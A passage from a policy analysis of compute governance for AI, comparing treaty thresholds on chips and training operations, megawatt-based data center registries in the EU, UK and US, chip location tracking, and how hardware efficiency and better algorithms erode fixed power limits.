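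They think consolidation is necessary because today's chips are not secure enough to monitor remotely. They expect it to take two to five years to develop mechanisms that would withstand a government trying to cheat in secret. Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already have the hardware features for a first version of remote control. That may be good enough for companies that fear losing their supplier, but a treaty has to deal with governments, which are a much harder case when they have good engineers and physical possession of the chips.

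### Why 16

The figure of 16 H100s follows largely from the training limits. At 50 percent utilization in 16-bit, 16 H100s perform 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, they take about 15 days to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring of training begins, and four years to reach the prohibited total of 10^24. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the speed. Their assumption is the better one under their own draft, which counts operations in the format the developer uses unless converting them to 16-bit gives a higher number.

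Setting the speed limit in TPP keeps these times fairly stable as chips improve. An owner could keep one Rubin, which would need 1.8 years to reach 10^24 operations in 4-bit at the same utilization. If the limit were instead the combined 16-bit speed of 16 H100s, the owner could keep three Rubins and reach 10^24 operations in 220 days.

Scher and colleagues accept that someone with 16 H100s could train a model past 10^22 FLOP without being monitored. They give two reasons: models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless, and the draft also bans research into better training methods. The two-year run would also be possible in principle. In a post explaining the training thresholds, MIRI says only that a 730-day run would be longer than any before and might be detected.

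The number is also practical. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual owns that many. A lower limit would affect more people and be harder to enforce, though Scher and colleagues think the limit may have to fall to eight. The earlier draft describes 16 as twice the limit that the book called clearly safe.

The proposal depends on 10^24 operations being the right threshold for prohibiting training, which MIRI calls a gamble. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a superintelligence. Developers can predict how a model's error in guessing text will fall as they add computing, but they can't tell from this what the model will be able to do, and the predictions assume that algorithms and data stay the same. Given this uncertainty, MIRI prefers a limit below the current frontier. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's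 gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both exceed the limit.

The margin is smaller than it looks, because MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, after two years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today, which is about twice what either of those models used.

### The argument over whether 16 is too low

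Critics find the threshold far too strict. The largest training runs have used about 5 × 10^26 operations. At 50 percent utilization and 10^15 operations per second per chip, 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years for such a run. One critic argued that since runs of that size hadn't caused a catastrophe, the agreement should allow larger clusters, and suggested about 64 H100s. A cluster of that size would need 50 years to match the largest runs even if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

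The critic's arithmetic is right, but Scher and colleagues reply that it uses the wrong total. They are concerned about totals starting at 10^24 operations, a five-hundredth of the critic's figure, because they expect the computing needed for dangerous capabilities to fall. If it falls threefold each year, it will drop tenfold in about two years, and in less than six years 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 5 × 10^26. Using 8-bit numbers halves all the computing times again.

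They also answer that a violator could use many small clusters at once. A hundred unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 operations in about a week, ignoring the losses from slow connections. If the limit were 64 chips, 25 clusters would be enough. Raising the limit means a secret project has to involve fewer sites, owners and technicians, which reduces the chance that somebody reveals it.

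Their reply is convincing as long as the limit stays at 10^24. A single owner with 64 H100s could pass it in six months without monitoring, so the critic's number makes sense only with a higher limit on training. The safety of a higher limit depends mostly on the research ban. If the ban works, the computing needed for a given capability stops falling and 16 chips is stricter than necessary, but if secret research continues at close to the present pace, 16 will soon be too many. Scher and colleagues worry especially about sudden breakthroughs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by one estimate, which is equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

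Enforcement is the weaker part of their case. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Scher and colleagues would rely on mandatory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers, all of which work better against a company than against a government. A reader of MIRI's post argued that superintelligence might turn out to require only 10^20 operations, which one H100 can perform in little over a day, and that no agreement could enforce a limit that low. The reader concluded that a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing such limits.

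A prohibition at 10^24 operations also faces a political objection, because it would ban models that neither EU nor California law singles out. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. Scher and colleagues point out that arms-control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, but those governments already agreed that the ships were dangerous.

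### Who may change the numbers

In ControlAI's scheme, an AI Safety Board within the regulator sets the thresholds for licences, with advice from a scientific group, and can order the shutdown of AI models. The board should be able to change the thresholds quickly, but a government that controls its board would also control the thresholds. *A Narrow Path* relies on regulators being adequately independent of politics, which would be hard to guarantee in China and perhaps in other countries.

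Aguirre wants a new international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency and its member countries would agree on computing limits, which the countries would then make law. The agency could lower a limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it once developers can show, to a standard close to mathematical proof, that larger systems are safe. The *Appendixes* don't specify how countries would vote or what happens if they disagree.

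Scher and colleagues provide the most detail. A technical body proposes changes, and an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, oversees that body. Either country can veto any change. In an emergency, the technical body's Director-General may immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The earlier draft had a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. If they couldn't reach consensus on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide. The United States or China could therefore have lost a vote on its own data centers, and neither is likely to sign a treaty that allows this. The newer version is more realistic, but when the two governments disagree, the old threshold stays in force and becomes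 looser in effect as algorithms improve.

The agreement could instead lower the threshold automatically every year unless both governments voted to keep it. This would suit the agreement's aim better, since disagreement would make the rule stricter. People who see a pause as temporary might prefer the opposite default, with limits that rise slightly every day on a published schedule to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends. Independent experts could still vote quickly to lower the limits after a discovery that reduced the computing needed for training.

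## Registries of data centers by megawatts

The treaty proposals count operations or chips, but lawmakers who already register or restrict data centers mostly measure them in megawatts. Most of these lawmakers were worried about electricity bills, water, emissions, or a hospital losing its computers rather than AI risk. An AI agreement might still be able to use their registries.

In a power-based registry, the operator of a site above the threshold reports the site's details to an authority, which decides what to publish. The main difficulty in drafting is defining the power figure, because a building's installed IT power, contracted grid capacity and measured draw can differ severalfold.

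### The EU database

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the operator of any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report. That is enough power for about 360 H100s. Empty space does not count toward the threshold until racks are installed. An operator that can't determine the installed power may instead report the rated IT load, which is the most that the building's power and cooling systems can support. In a half-empty building, the rated load is twice the installed power. The operator must indicate which measure it used.

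Reports are due by May 15 each year and cover the previous calendar year. If the installed power changed during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. This is reasonable for energy statistics but bad for tracking AI sites, which can grow very quickly. If a site has 10 megawatts of equipment and adds 120 on December 1, its average for the year is 20 megawatts, which the operator reports the following May. The full 130 megawatts doesn't appear in the database until the May after that, more than 17 months after the equipment was added.

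Operators have to supply a great deal besides power:

- the site's name, municipality, owner, operator and opening date
- its floor area, and how much spare power and cooling equipment it has
- its yearly energy use, in total and for the IT equipment alone
- its water use, refrigerants, reused heat and renewable energy
- its storage capacity and its data traffic in and out

Operators must also keep a record of their meters and measurement points for at least ten years, so an auditor could check old figures. Officials can check the installed power a site declared against its energy use. For example, a site that used 438 million kilowatt-hours in a year drew 50 megawatts on average.

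None of these entries identifies AI chips. Under the regulation, operators report the computing capacity of their servers, but the figures come from a standard efficiency test, and operators may look them up by the model of a server's CPU, its general-purpose processor. An official could still guess which sites do AI work by dividing installed power by computer-room floor area, since AI racks draw far more power than ordinary ones.

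The registry also leaves out data centers' customers. In a colocation data center, the operator rents out space, power and cooling, and customers bring their own machines. The operator reports to the registry and may collect the necessary figures from customers through an anonymous system. If the Amazon campus that Anthropic uses were in Europe, the database would name Amazon but not Anthropic.

The Commission can see every entry, and each member state can see those for its own territory. Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The registry gives the public only national and EU totals, averages, and a count of sites by size. The top size category is everything above 10 megawatts, so the published figures do not distinguish an 11-megawatt site from a gigawatt campus. Separately, the EU directive behind the regulation requires owners and operators to publish some information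 themselves, except where the law protects business secrets.

A draft amendment that the European Commission (2026) prepared in March would make the location less precise by replacing the municipality with a statistical region. This hardly matters for energy planning, but an address would be more useful to an inspector.

A database built from declarations can't show who failed to declare. To judge compliance in the first reporting round, *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* compares the number of sites that reported in each member state with an estimate of how many exist. Any compliance rate calculated this way is only as accurate as the estimate. Operators in the first round could also leave out many of the figures, including total energy use, if they had technical reasons and explained them.

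As with deciding where one cluster ends, the EU regulation doesn't say how to tell a single data center made up of several buildings from a campus of several data centers, each with an operator who reports separately. This rarely lets a big site escape the 500-kilowatt threshold, because each part would be over it anyway. It would matter a lot at a threshold of 100 megawatts, which a big site could exceed as a whole even if none of its parts did.

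### The UK bill

British ministers want to register data centers to help keep them running. The UK government's factsheet *Data centres* cites a heatwave in July 2022, when two data centers serving a hospital trust failed and took down most of the clinical computer systems at three hospitals. No law sets minimum security standards for such sites.

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would regulate data centers from 1 megawatt if they serve outside customers, and from 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner's business. The threshold is lower for shared sites because a failure there hurts more people. In committee, the minister Kanishka Narayan described capacity as a proxy for how essential a site is, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*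 (2026). Narayan added that the bill could partly cover smaller but critical sites as suppliers to essential services.

The British measure is the "rated IT load", which the bill defines as the maximum electrical power available to the IT equipment. This is close to the EU's fallback figure. A new building with 20 megawatts of power and cooling for its computer halls would be over the threshold on the day it opened, even with only one rack in it. The factsheet, however, describes the rated load as the power supplied to installed equipment in normal operation, which could be far lower. If the bill passes with its original definition, that definition will override the factsheet, but an operator with a half-empty hall might well read only the factsheet and think the site is under the threshold.

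Operators would have three months after designation to notify Ofcom, the communications regulator. They would have to provide a name, an address, contact details and a representative, which is much less than the EU requires. Ministers could add other kinds of information through secondary legislation, so a later government could presumably ask for the number of AI chips without a new act. Ofcom could also demand information, interview staff and enter buildings to examine the equipment, which are stronger powers than any in the EU regulation.

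The Commons considered amendments from the Lords on November 24, 2026, and the bill was due back in the Lords on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was therefore near the end of its passage but not yet law. AI entered the bill late, as a cybersecurity issue. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports a government amendment of October 19 meant to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen. The amendment doesn't change the megawatt thresholds.

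### The federal order for projects above 100 megawatts

President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, offers faster permits, federal land and possible financial support to "data center projects". It defines these as facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI, including training, running models, simulation and generating synthetic data. This threshold gives owners a reason to make their facilities look big, whereas thresholds usually do the opposite.

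This order comes closer than any other rule in force to measuring AI in megawatts, but its numbers may be unreliable. A developer with 90 megawatts of AI chips and 20 megawatts of ordinary servers has an incentive to call all of it AI. The order doesn't specify whether cooling counts toward the load. If it does, a site with 75 megawatts of IT equipment could qualify. "New load" also excludes power a site already draws, so a 500-megawatt campus that adds 80 megawatts doesn't qualify.

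A project must also meet one of several other conditions, such as $500 million of committed investment. The investment condition adds almost no further restriction for a data center, because $500 million pays for about 13 megawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

The order could indirectly produce a partial registry, since officials may list qualifying projects and their permit schedules on a public federal website. According to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way*, a data center in Richmond became the first covered by FAST-41, a program that sets coordinated timetables for federal permits, in April 2026. Developers who need no federal permit, or don't want the program's help, have no reason to appear on the list.

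The UK also uses megawatts in a policy to encourage data center construction. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes five "AI Growth Zones" that can support data centers of over 500 megawatts and offer them quicker grid connections and cheaper power.

### State and federal moratoria

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause permits for large data centers. The governor's order applies to facilities that "consume or can consume" at least 50 megawatts. It suspends certain environmental approvals while the state writes broader rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Developers had asked to connect more than 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* lists grid reliability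 and capacity, consumers' bills, fresh water and the environment as the order's reasons, but not the dangers of AI models.

The words "can consume" prevent a developer from avoiding the threshold by promising to use less power. The level of the threshold was more contentious. Six weeks earlier, the legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium, covering data centers with a peak demand of at least 20 megawatts, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). A 30-megawatt project exceeds the legislature's threshold but not the governor's.

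In April, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on new data centers, as Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported. The bill would have barred new data centers with loads of at least 20 megawatts until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it.

A federal bill uses a similar threshold to address a much larger concern, that AI could wipe out humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products before release. Its findings quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced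 the House version in June 2026. The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

The bill's drafters tried to define an AI data center so that the power threshold would not cover sites unrelated to AI. A site counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It also counts if it exceeds 20 megawatts and either can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack or has liquid cooling for its hardware. An inspector can check the power supply and cooling without seeing any code.

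These physical tests work well for the newest chips but less well for older ones. By NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site, a rack of 72 accounts for 180 kilowatts, nine times the limit. An eight-chip H100 server needs only about 11 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment. An owner who designed an air-cooled hall with one such server per rack would pass both tests, though the building would have to be larger. The owner would then have to argue about the term "at scale". Some sites that do no AI work would fail the tests, such as a large cryptocurrency mine that keeps its machines in tanks of coolant.

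The bill treats adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites as one data center if a single company controls them. If a fast fiber line counts as a connection, this could include a company's campuses in different states.

During the moratorium, the Department of Energy would publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, covering its energy and water use, finances, wages and noise. The department could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check the information. Although the bill's stated purpose is to protect the public from AI, the reports wouldn't have to include the number of chips, their speed, or who trains which models on them.

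### The disclosure bill

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054) in the US Senate on July 21, 2026. The bill, which concerns public resources and taxes, would require annual reports from every data center with a "power demand" of 25 megawatts or more. Senator Dick Durbin had introduced *S. 4213*, a bill on reporting energy and water use, in March 2026.

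Warner's bill is the most useful of these texts as a model for an AI registry, though it wasn't written as one. Operators would file an estimate 180 days before a site opens, then report its monthly electricity use, peak demand in megawatts, average PUE (the ratio of total power to IT power) and long-term power contracts. They would also report how much of the electricity they generate themselves and how, so the gas turbines that powered Colossus in its first months would appear in the record. The federal government would publish the reports site by site, whereas the EU publishes only totals.

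The bill would also let federal officials, or states that choose to run the system themselves, ask the electric utility for the same information, and it would void any confidentiality agreement that stood in the way. An operator who understated a site's power would then be contradicting the utility's records. The 2024 proposed US rule on computing clusters had no comparable provision.

Penalties reach $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report or filing false figures. The higher rate adds up to $36.5 million a year, a serious penalty for a 25-megawatt site that costs around $950 million to build. For a gigawatt campus, it is about a tenth of a percent of the construction cost, so a company that badly wanted secrecy could afford it.

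The bill doesn't define "power demand", the measure its threshold uses, so the term could mean peak draw, design capacity or contracted grid capacity. Operators may also report the electricity they "contracted for or consumed" each month, and the two amounts can differ greatly.

A separate part of the bill, which withdraws a tax break from AI data centers, shows how awkward it is to define them by use. A building qualifies if it has at least one graphics chip and at least 20 percent of it is used for AI, but that could mean 20 percent of the floor space, the power or the machines' time. The definition also excludes any building with a gold or platinum environmental certificate, so a gigawatt campus full of AI chips might not count as an AI data center for tax purposes. The disclosure part avoids these disputes by defining data centers by megawatts, without reference to AI.

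### One building under six rules

A data center's size in megawatts depends heavily on which power figure is used. For example, the halls of an imaginary site can supply 20 megawatts to IT equipment, but the owner has installed only 10 megawatts' worth so far. Cooling and losses add 40 percent, so the site draws 14 megawatts at peak now and would draw 28 when full. The owner hopes to build a second building and has a grid contract for 60 megawatts.

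| Rule | Threshold | Figure that counts | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting duty | 0.5 MW | Installed IT power: 10 MW | Yes |
| UK bill | 1 MW, or 10 MW for own use | Power available to IT equipment: 20 MW | Yes |
| Federal moratorium bill | Over 20 MW | Rated capacity or peak load: 28 MW | Yes, if it has dense racks or liquid cooling |
| Warner's disclosure bill | 25 MW | "Power demand": 14, 28 or 60 MW | Unclear |
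| New York order | 50 MW | What the site consumes or can consume: 28 MW | No |
| US permitting order | Over 100 MW | New load for AI: at most 60 MW | No |

The answer for New York would change if officials took "can consume" to mean the amount of power in the grid contract. For a rule about AI, installed IT power is the closest measure of the computing a site can do today, while rated load better indicates what it could do next year. A registry could easily record both. It should also record the grid contract as a sign of the owner's plans, but a threshold based on the contract would miss every site with its own power plant.

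### Declaring every data center above 5 megawatts

An international agreement could start from the same kind of list. Scher and Thiergart discuss having countries declare all their data centers above about 5 megawatts. That threshold is ten times the EU's and five times the one the UK proposes for shared sites, so the paperwork would be manageable.

The difficulty is verifying what operators declare. The EU can rely on operators' own reports of waste heat, but a rival government would want proof that a building contains no undeclared AI chips, which requires inspections. Since most data centers of this size have no AI chips, inspectors would spend much of their time at sites that store ordinary data such as email and bank records.

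AI's share of data center power has grown since Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, because companies build the newest giant sites for it. Clark and colleagues put the capacity of all data centers in the UK at roughly 2 gigawatts, and the New Carlisle campus alone has about half as much. But this growth helps inspectors less than it seems to, because their workload depends on the number of buildings. A gigawatt campus greatly increases AI's share of the power but adds only one entry to the list, which still includes hundreds of ordinary data centers between 5 and 50 megawatts. A threshold of 100 megawatts would produce a much shorter list with a higher proportion of AI sites, but developers could still hide a lot of AI computing in data centers below it.

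Even a threshold of 5 megawatts leaves some room for evasion. The 20 secret sites in Scher and Thiergart's example would each draw about 6 megawatts, which is above the threshold. The state could get below it by spreading the same capacity over 25 sites, which would not be much harder for a government already willing to cheat.

Lawmakers already plan to exempt governments' secret sites from domestic registries. The UK bill excludes data centers run by the intelligence services, and commercial services to the extent that they handle the government's "secret" or "top secret" material. Warner's bill excludes data centers that the federal government owns and operates exclusively for itself, and allows security exemptions for those it shares with private customers. Governments that keep these sites from their own regulators are unlikely to disclose them to rivals.

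### Registering chips instead of buildings

Besides distributed training and the small number of chip factories, Scher and Thiergart give two reasons for tracking chips instead of data centers. Secret data centers may be hard to detect, and chips are closer than buildings to the activity the agreement is about.

A chip registry begins with a declaration of where every AI chip is. Inspectors visit and count the chips to confirm it, then install cameras to make sure the declared chips don't leave. Governments could do this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

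Later, the chips could report their location. A chip would answer messages from servers in known places, signing each answer with a private key. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers from the server, and answers to several servers narrow down the area. This would show roughly where a chip is without anyone entering the building, which might suit governments that want to keep what is inside secret. But anyone who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably need better protection against tampering.

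Counting chips only partly solves the problem of secret sites. An intelligence agency with no AI chips could keep a classified data center secret, at least if the other side trusted the sales records. An agency that owns thousands of AI chips would still have to reveal something about them, and a rival would most want to see the sites that hold them.

The chip registry also depends on a complete first count. Chips smuggled or bought before the agreement have no entry, but a list of data centers can help inspectors find them because they need electricity to run. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors should in practice track both chips and data centers, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

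### The case for power

The best argument for using megawatts is that utilities already measure them. A utility has to meter large customers to bill them, and has to know years ahead how much power a new site will need. It does this regardless of what the machines do, and officials can't learn about code, data or customers from its records. Companies that would resist inspections of their server rooms already accept this metering.

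A power registry doesn't require a legal definition of an AI chip or the cooperation of chipmakers. It would also cover data centers that use a new kind of processor from an unfamiliar company.

Power figures still don't show what the machines are doing. In principle, inspectors might distinguish training from other work by how a chip's power use rises and falls, but Scher and Thiergart think this would probably be difficult if a government were trying to disguise its training. Rising chip efficiency would also soon create a problem for the federal moratorium, because the bill forbids "upgrading" a data center without defining the word. If replacing old chips with faster ones of the same wattage doesn't count as upgrading, a site could multiply its computing speed during the moratorium.

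The easiest improvement would be to add chips to the power registries that governments have or are about to create. The EU could amend its annex to ask for the type and number of AI chips at each site, and British ministers could do something similar by regulation. Each country would then have a list of buildings, the power they use and the chips inside them, and could compare the three. That should be enough for a government to know what is on its own territory. To use the registries for a treaty, governments would also have to share the entries for individual sites, which the EU's confidentiality rule currently forbids, and decide what to do about buildings they leave off their own lists.

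## How more efficient chips weaken a fixed power limit

Each new generation of chips does more computing per watt, so a data center can become several times faster on the same grid connection. A fixed limit in megawatts therefore permits more computing every year.

A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's energy efficiency, in operations per second per watt, is also the number of operations it performs per joule. A site's computing speed C is its power P multiplied by its efficiency e. If efficiency grows by a fraction g each year while the limit stays at P, the permitted speed after t years is

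C(t) = P × e₀ × (1 + g)^t

where e₀ is the efficiency at the start. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives g as 0.4 for the best AI chips. At that rate the permitted speed doubles in about two years and grows 5.4-fold in five.

A limit of 10 megawatts of facility power would allow roughly 6,000 H100s, since each needs about 1.7 kilowatts once its share of servers, networking and cooling is included. Five years later, more efficient chips would allow the equivalent of 32,000 H100s within the same limit.

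To hold the permitted speed constant, lawmakers have to divide the limit by the same factor each year. A 10-megawatt limit would have to fall to 7.1 megawatts after one year, 5.1 after two, 3.6 after three, 2.6 after four and 1.9 after five.

The formula describes what an owner could do with the newest chips. In practice, a site's speed stays flat for years and then jumps when the owner replaces its chips. The two xAI sites in Memphis, now owned by SpaceXAI, show roughly how large a jump could be. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the older site has a mix of H100s, H200s and B200s equal to 276,000 H100s on 340 megawatts of IT power, or about 810 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has only B200s and B300s and gets about 1,180 per megawatt, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. If the owner refitted Colossus 1 to match that ratio, it would reach about 400,000 H100-equivalents with the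 same IT power.

### The power needed for 10^20 operations per second

More efficient chips also reduce the power that a site needs to reach the 2023 reporting line of 10^20 operations per second. The table gives the facility power needed with three generations of NVIDIA chips. The Blackwell figures are based on the first part of Colossus 2, which has about 110,000 GB200 chips on 239 megawatts of IT power. Facility power is 1.2 times IT power for both the H100 and Blackwell. The Rubin figures are based on NVIDIA's claim that a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 chips.

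| Chip | Site power per chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.7 kW | 170 MW | 85 MW | none |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2.6 kW | 104 MW | 52 MW | 26 MW |
| Rubin | 2.5 kW | 63 MW | 14 MW | 7 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, which would put the first cell at about 100 megawatts. Their figure leaves little room for cooling and networking. The Rubin row may also be too low, because it relies on the manufacturer's number, which has a much faster chip using slightly less power than its predecessor.

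Even so, the power a site needs to cross the line in 16-bit has fallen from 170 megawatts to 63 in about four years, an efficiency gain of 28 percent a year. In 8-bit the gain is 56 percent a year. If each chip runs in its fastest format, the power needed falls from 85 megawatts to 7, a gain of 86 percent a year. Drafters who choose a number format for the rule are therefore also choosing a value of g, even if they don't realize it.

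Epoch AI's study of the largest AI supercomputers gives a lower estimate of efficiency gains. It found that between 2019 and 2025 their speed grew 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled each year, so their speed per watt rose about 25 percent a year. Whole systems include networking and other equipment that improves more slowly than the chips do.

| Where g comes from | Gain per year | Permitted speed after five years | What a 10 MW limit must fall to |
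|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI supercomputers | 25% | 3.1 times | 3.3 MW |
| H100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 28% | 3.4 times | 2.9 MW |
| Leading chips, Epoch AI's 2024 trend | 40% | 5.4 times | 1.9 MW |
| H100 to Rubin, 8-bit | 56% | 9.2 times | 1.1 MW |
| H100 to Rubin, fastest format | 86% | 22 times | 0.45 MW |

Forty percent is a reasonable middle value, but it's an old estimate, and the true figure for a rule written today could be much higher or lower. At every rate in the table, a power limit left unchanged for five years allows at least three times the computing it was meant to allow.

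Manufacturers' efficiency claims can be higher still. In a study of Huawei's chip plans, Epoch AI reports NVIDIA's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. The peak speeds in the first table give a factor of 1.7 in 16-bit and about 3.6 in the shorter formats. Comparing Rubin's sparse 4-bit speed with Blackwell's dense 4-bit speed gives a factor of about 5.2, so NVIDIA may have made a similar comparison, or it may have measured a particular workload. In either case, a regulator shouldn't use 5.4 in the formula.

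### Where the efficiency comes from

The gains have several causes, and some will probably run out before others.

Better manufacturing is the oldest way to make chips more efficient. Smaller transistors generally use less energy per switch and let designers fit more circuits in the same area. According to Epoch AI, the process used for Rubin packs 224 million transistors into a square millimeter, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is aiming for two denser generations by 2028 and 2029. These improvements are expensive, but there is no sign that they will stop this decade.

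Chipmakers also get more speed from each chip by putting more silicon in the package. Blackwell joins two very large dies (single pieces of silicon), and NVIDIA's next design after Rubin will reportedly stack them. This affects a rule that counts chips much more than one that counts megawatts, because a package with twice the silicon also draws roughly twice the power, although packing the parts closely saves some of the energy used to move data.

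Designing chips specifically for AI work also makes them more efficient. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of 16-bit calculations had risen by 36 percent a year, and credited specialized designs as well as manufacturing. The largest gain came from adding tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply blocks of numbers. Designers can add them for the first time only once, but they continue to make smaller improvements. For instance, NVIDIA says that moving some control circuits into the memory stacks will cut the memory's power use by 15 percent.

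Shorter number formats have contributed most of the recent improvement in efficiency, but gains from this source are also the most likely to run out. A Rubin site needs 63 megawatts to perform 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit format but only 7 megawatts in 4-bit. Going from four bits to two would leave each number only four possible values. Researchers may make that work for some models, but they can't halve the length many more times.

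Cooling has the least room left for improvement. An owner who cuts the ratio of facility power to IT power from 1.4 to 1.2 can run 17 percent more computing equipment on the same supply. Going from 1.2 to a perfect 1.0 would add another 20 percent, about half of what chips gain in an average year. A limit on IT power doesn't count power used for cooling, so it weakens slightly more slowly than a limit on facility power.

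Chip efficiency has a physical ceiling, but it's too far away to keep a fixed power limit effective. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* gives roughly even odds that chips built with today's kind of transistor will stop improving somewhere between 6 × 10^13 and 1.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12. If efficiency grew 40 percent a year from that level, it would reach the bottom of the range in 11 years and the top in 21.

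### Why agents gained more than peak speed did

Peak speed per watt understates how much more useful a site can become. In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* how much work the world's AI chips could do running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. That capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, largely because of newer chips, while the chips' total 8-bit speed had grown only 2.6-fold.

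Running a chatbot or an agent depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and an agent adds to the reading as the record of its own work grows. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by their speed.

A chip's peak speed doesn't reflect the speed of its links to other chips, which can matter as much as its memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so several chips must each hold part of it and exchange results for every token. In a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, each can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, but only 100 to chips outside the rack. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a model that needs more than eight of them has to send some of its traffic over slower connections, while the same model can run within a single Blackwell rack.

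The 4.6-fold growth in agent work is too high to use as the growth factor in the formula for a power limit, because part of it comes from the world having more chips, which use more electricity. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6, the growth in the chips' total peak speed, shows that they could do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of peak speed as a year earlier. If their peak speed per watt also rose by 40 percent, agent work per watt rose about 2.5-fold. A 10-megawatt limit meant to hold agent work constant would then have had to fall to 4 megawatts within the year.

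One exceptional year doesn't establish a trend, though, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. A result for one workload also depends on choices unrelated to the hardware, such as the model, the length of its tasks and how quickly each user wants an answer. Epoch AI notes that on identical chips, the software that manages the work can change performance more than tenfold. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026) describes a year of energy savings from software alone, with the same model on the same hardware. Those savings would have weakened a fixed power limit by the same amount without any new chips.

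Peak speed is still the better basis for a legal formula, but a government worried about large numbers of agents should expect its power limit to weaken faster than g suggests.

### Adding better algorithms

None of the hardware gains so far weaken a limit on operations per second, because it applies to the operations themselves. Better training methods do weaken it, since they cut the computing needed for the same result by about two thirds each year, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use.

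*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes three estimates of this saving. Epoch AI estimates a halving about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the factor at about 4. Gundlach and colleagues got about 3 from the fall in open-model prices, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. The estimates are close but don't really confirm one another, because prices reflect the cost of running a model, not the cost of training one, and Amodei offered his figure as a guess.

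With a factor of 3 for algorithms and 1.4 for chips, the ability that a fixed number of megawatts can support grows by

1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times a year

To hold AI ability constant, a power limit would have to fall nearly 18-fold over two years and about 1,300-fold over five. A 10-megawatt limit would have to fall to under 8 kilowatts after five years, which is less than one eight-chip H100 server uses. A limit on computing speed would have to fall less over the same five years, from 10^20 operations per second to about 4 × 10^17, the 16-bit speed of some 400 H100s.

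The last figure may be too high to serve as a forecast. Some improvements in training may pay off only in very large runs, and a developer confined to one server would struggle to discover or test them. Multiplying the rates can also count the same gain twice. When developers learn to train in 4-bit, the gain counts as chip efficiency if g uses each chip's fastest format, and again as a better training method if researchers still count operations in 16-bit. Even if algorithms improved by only 30 percent a year, though, chips and algorithms together would improve 1.8-fold a year, or about 20-fold in five years.

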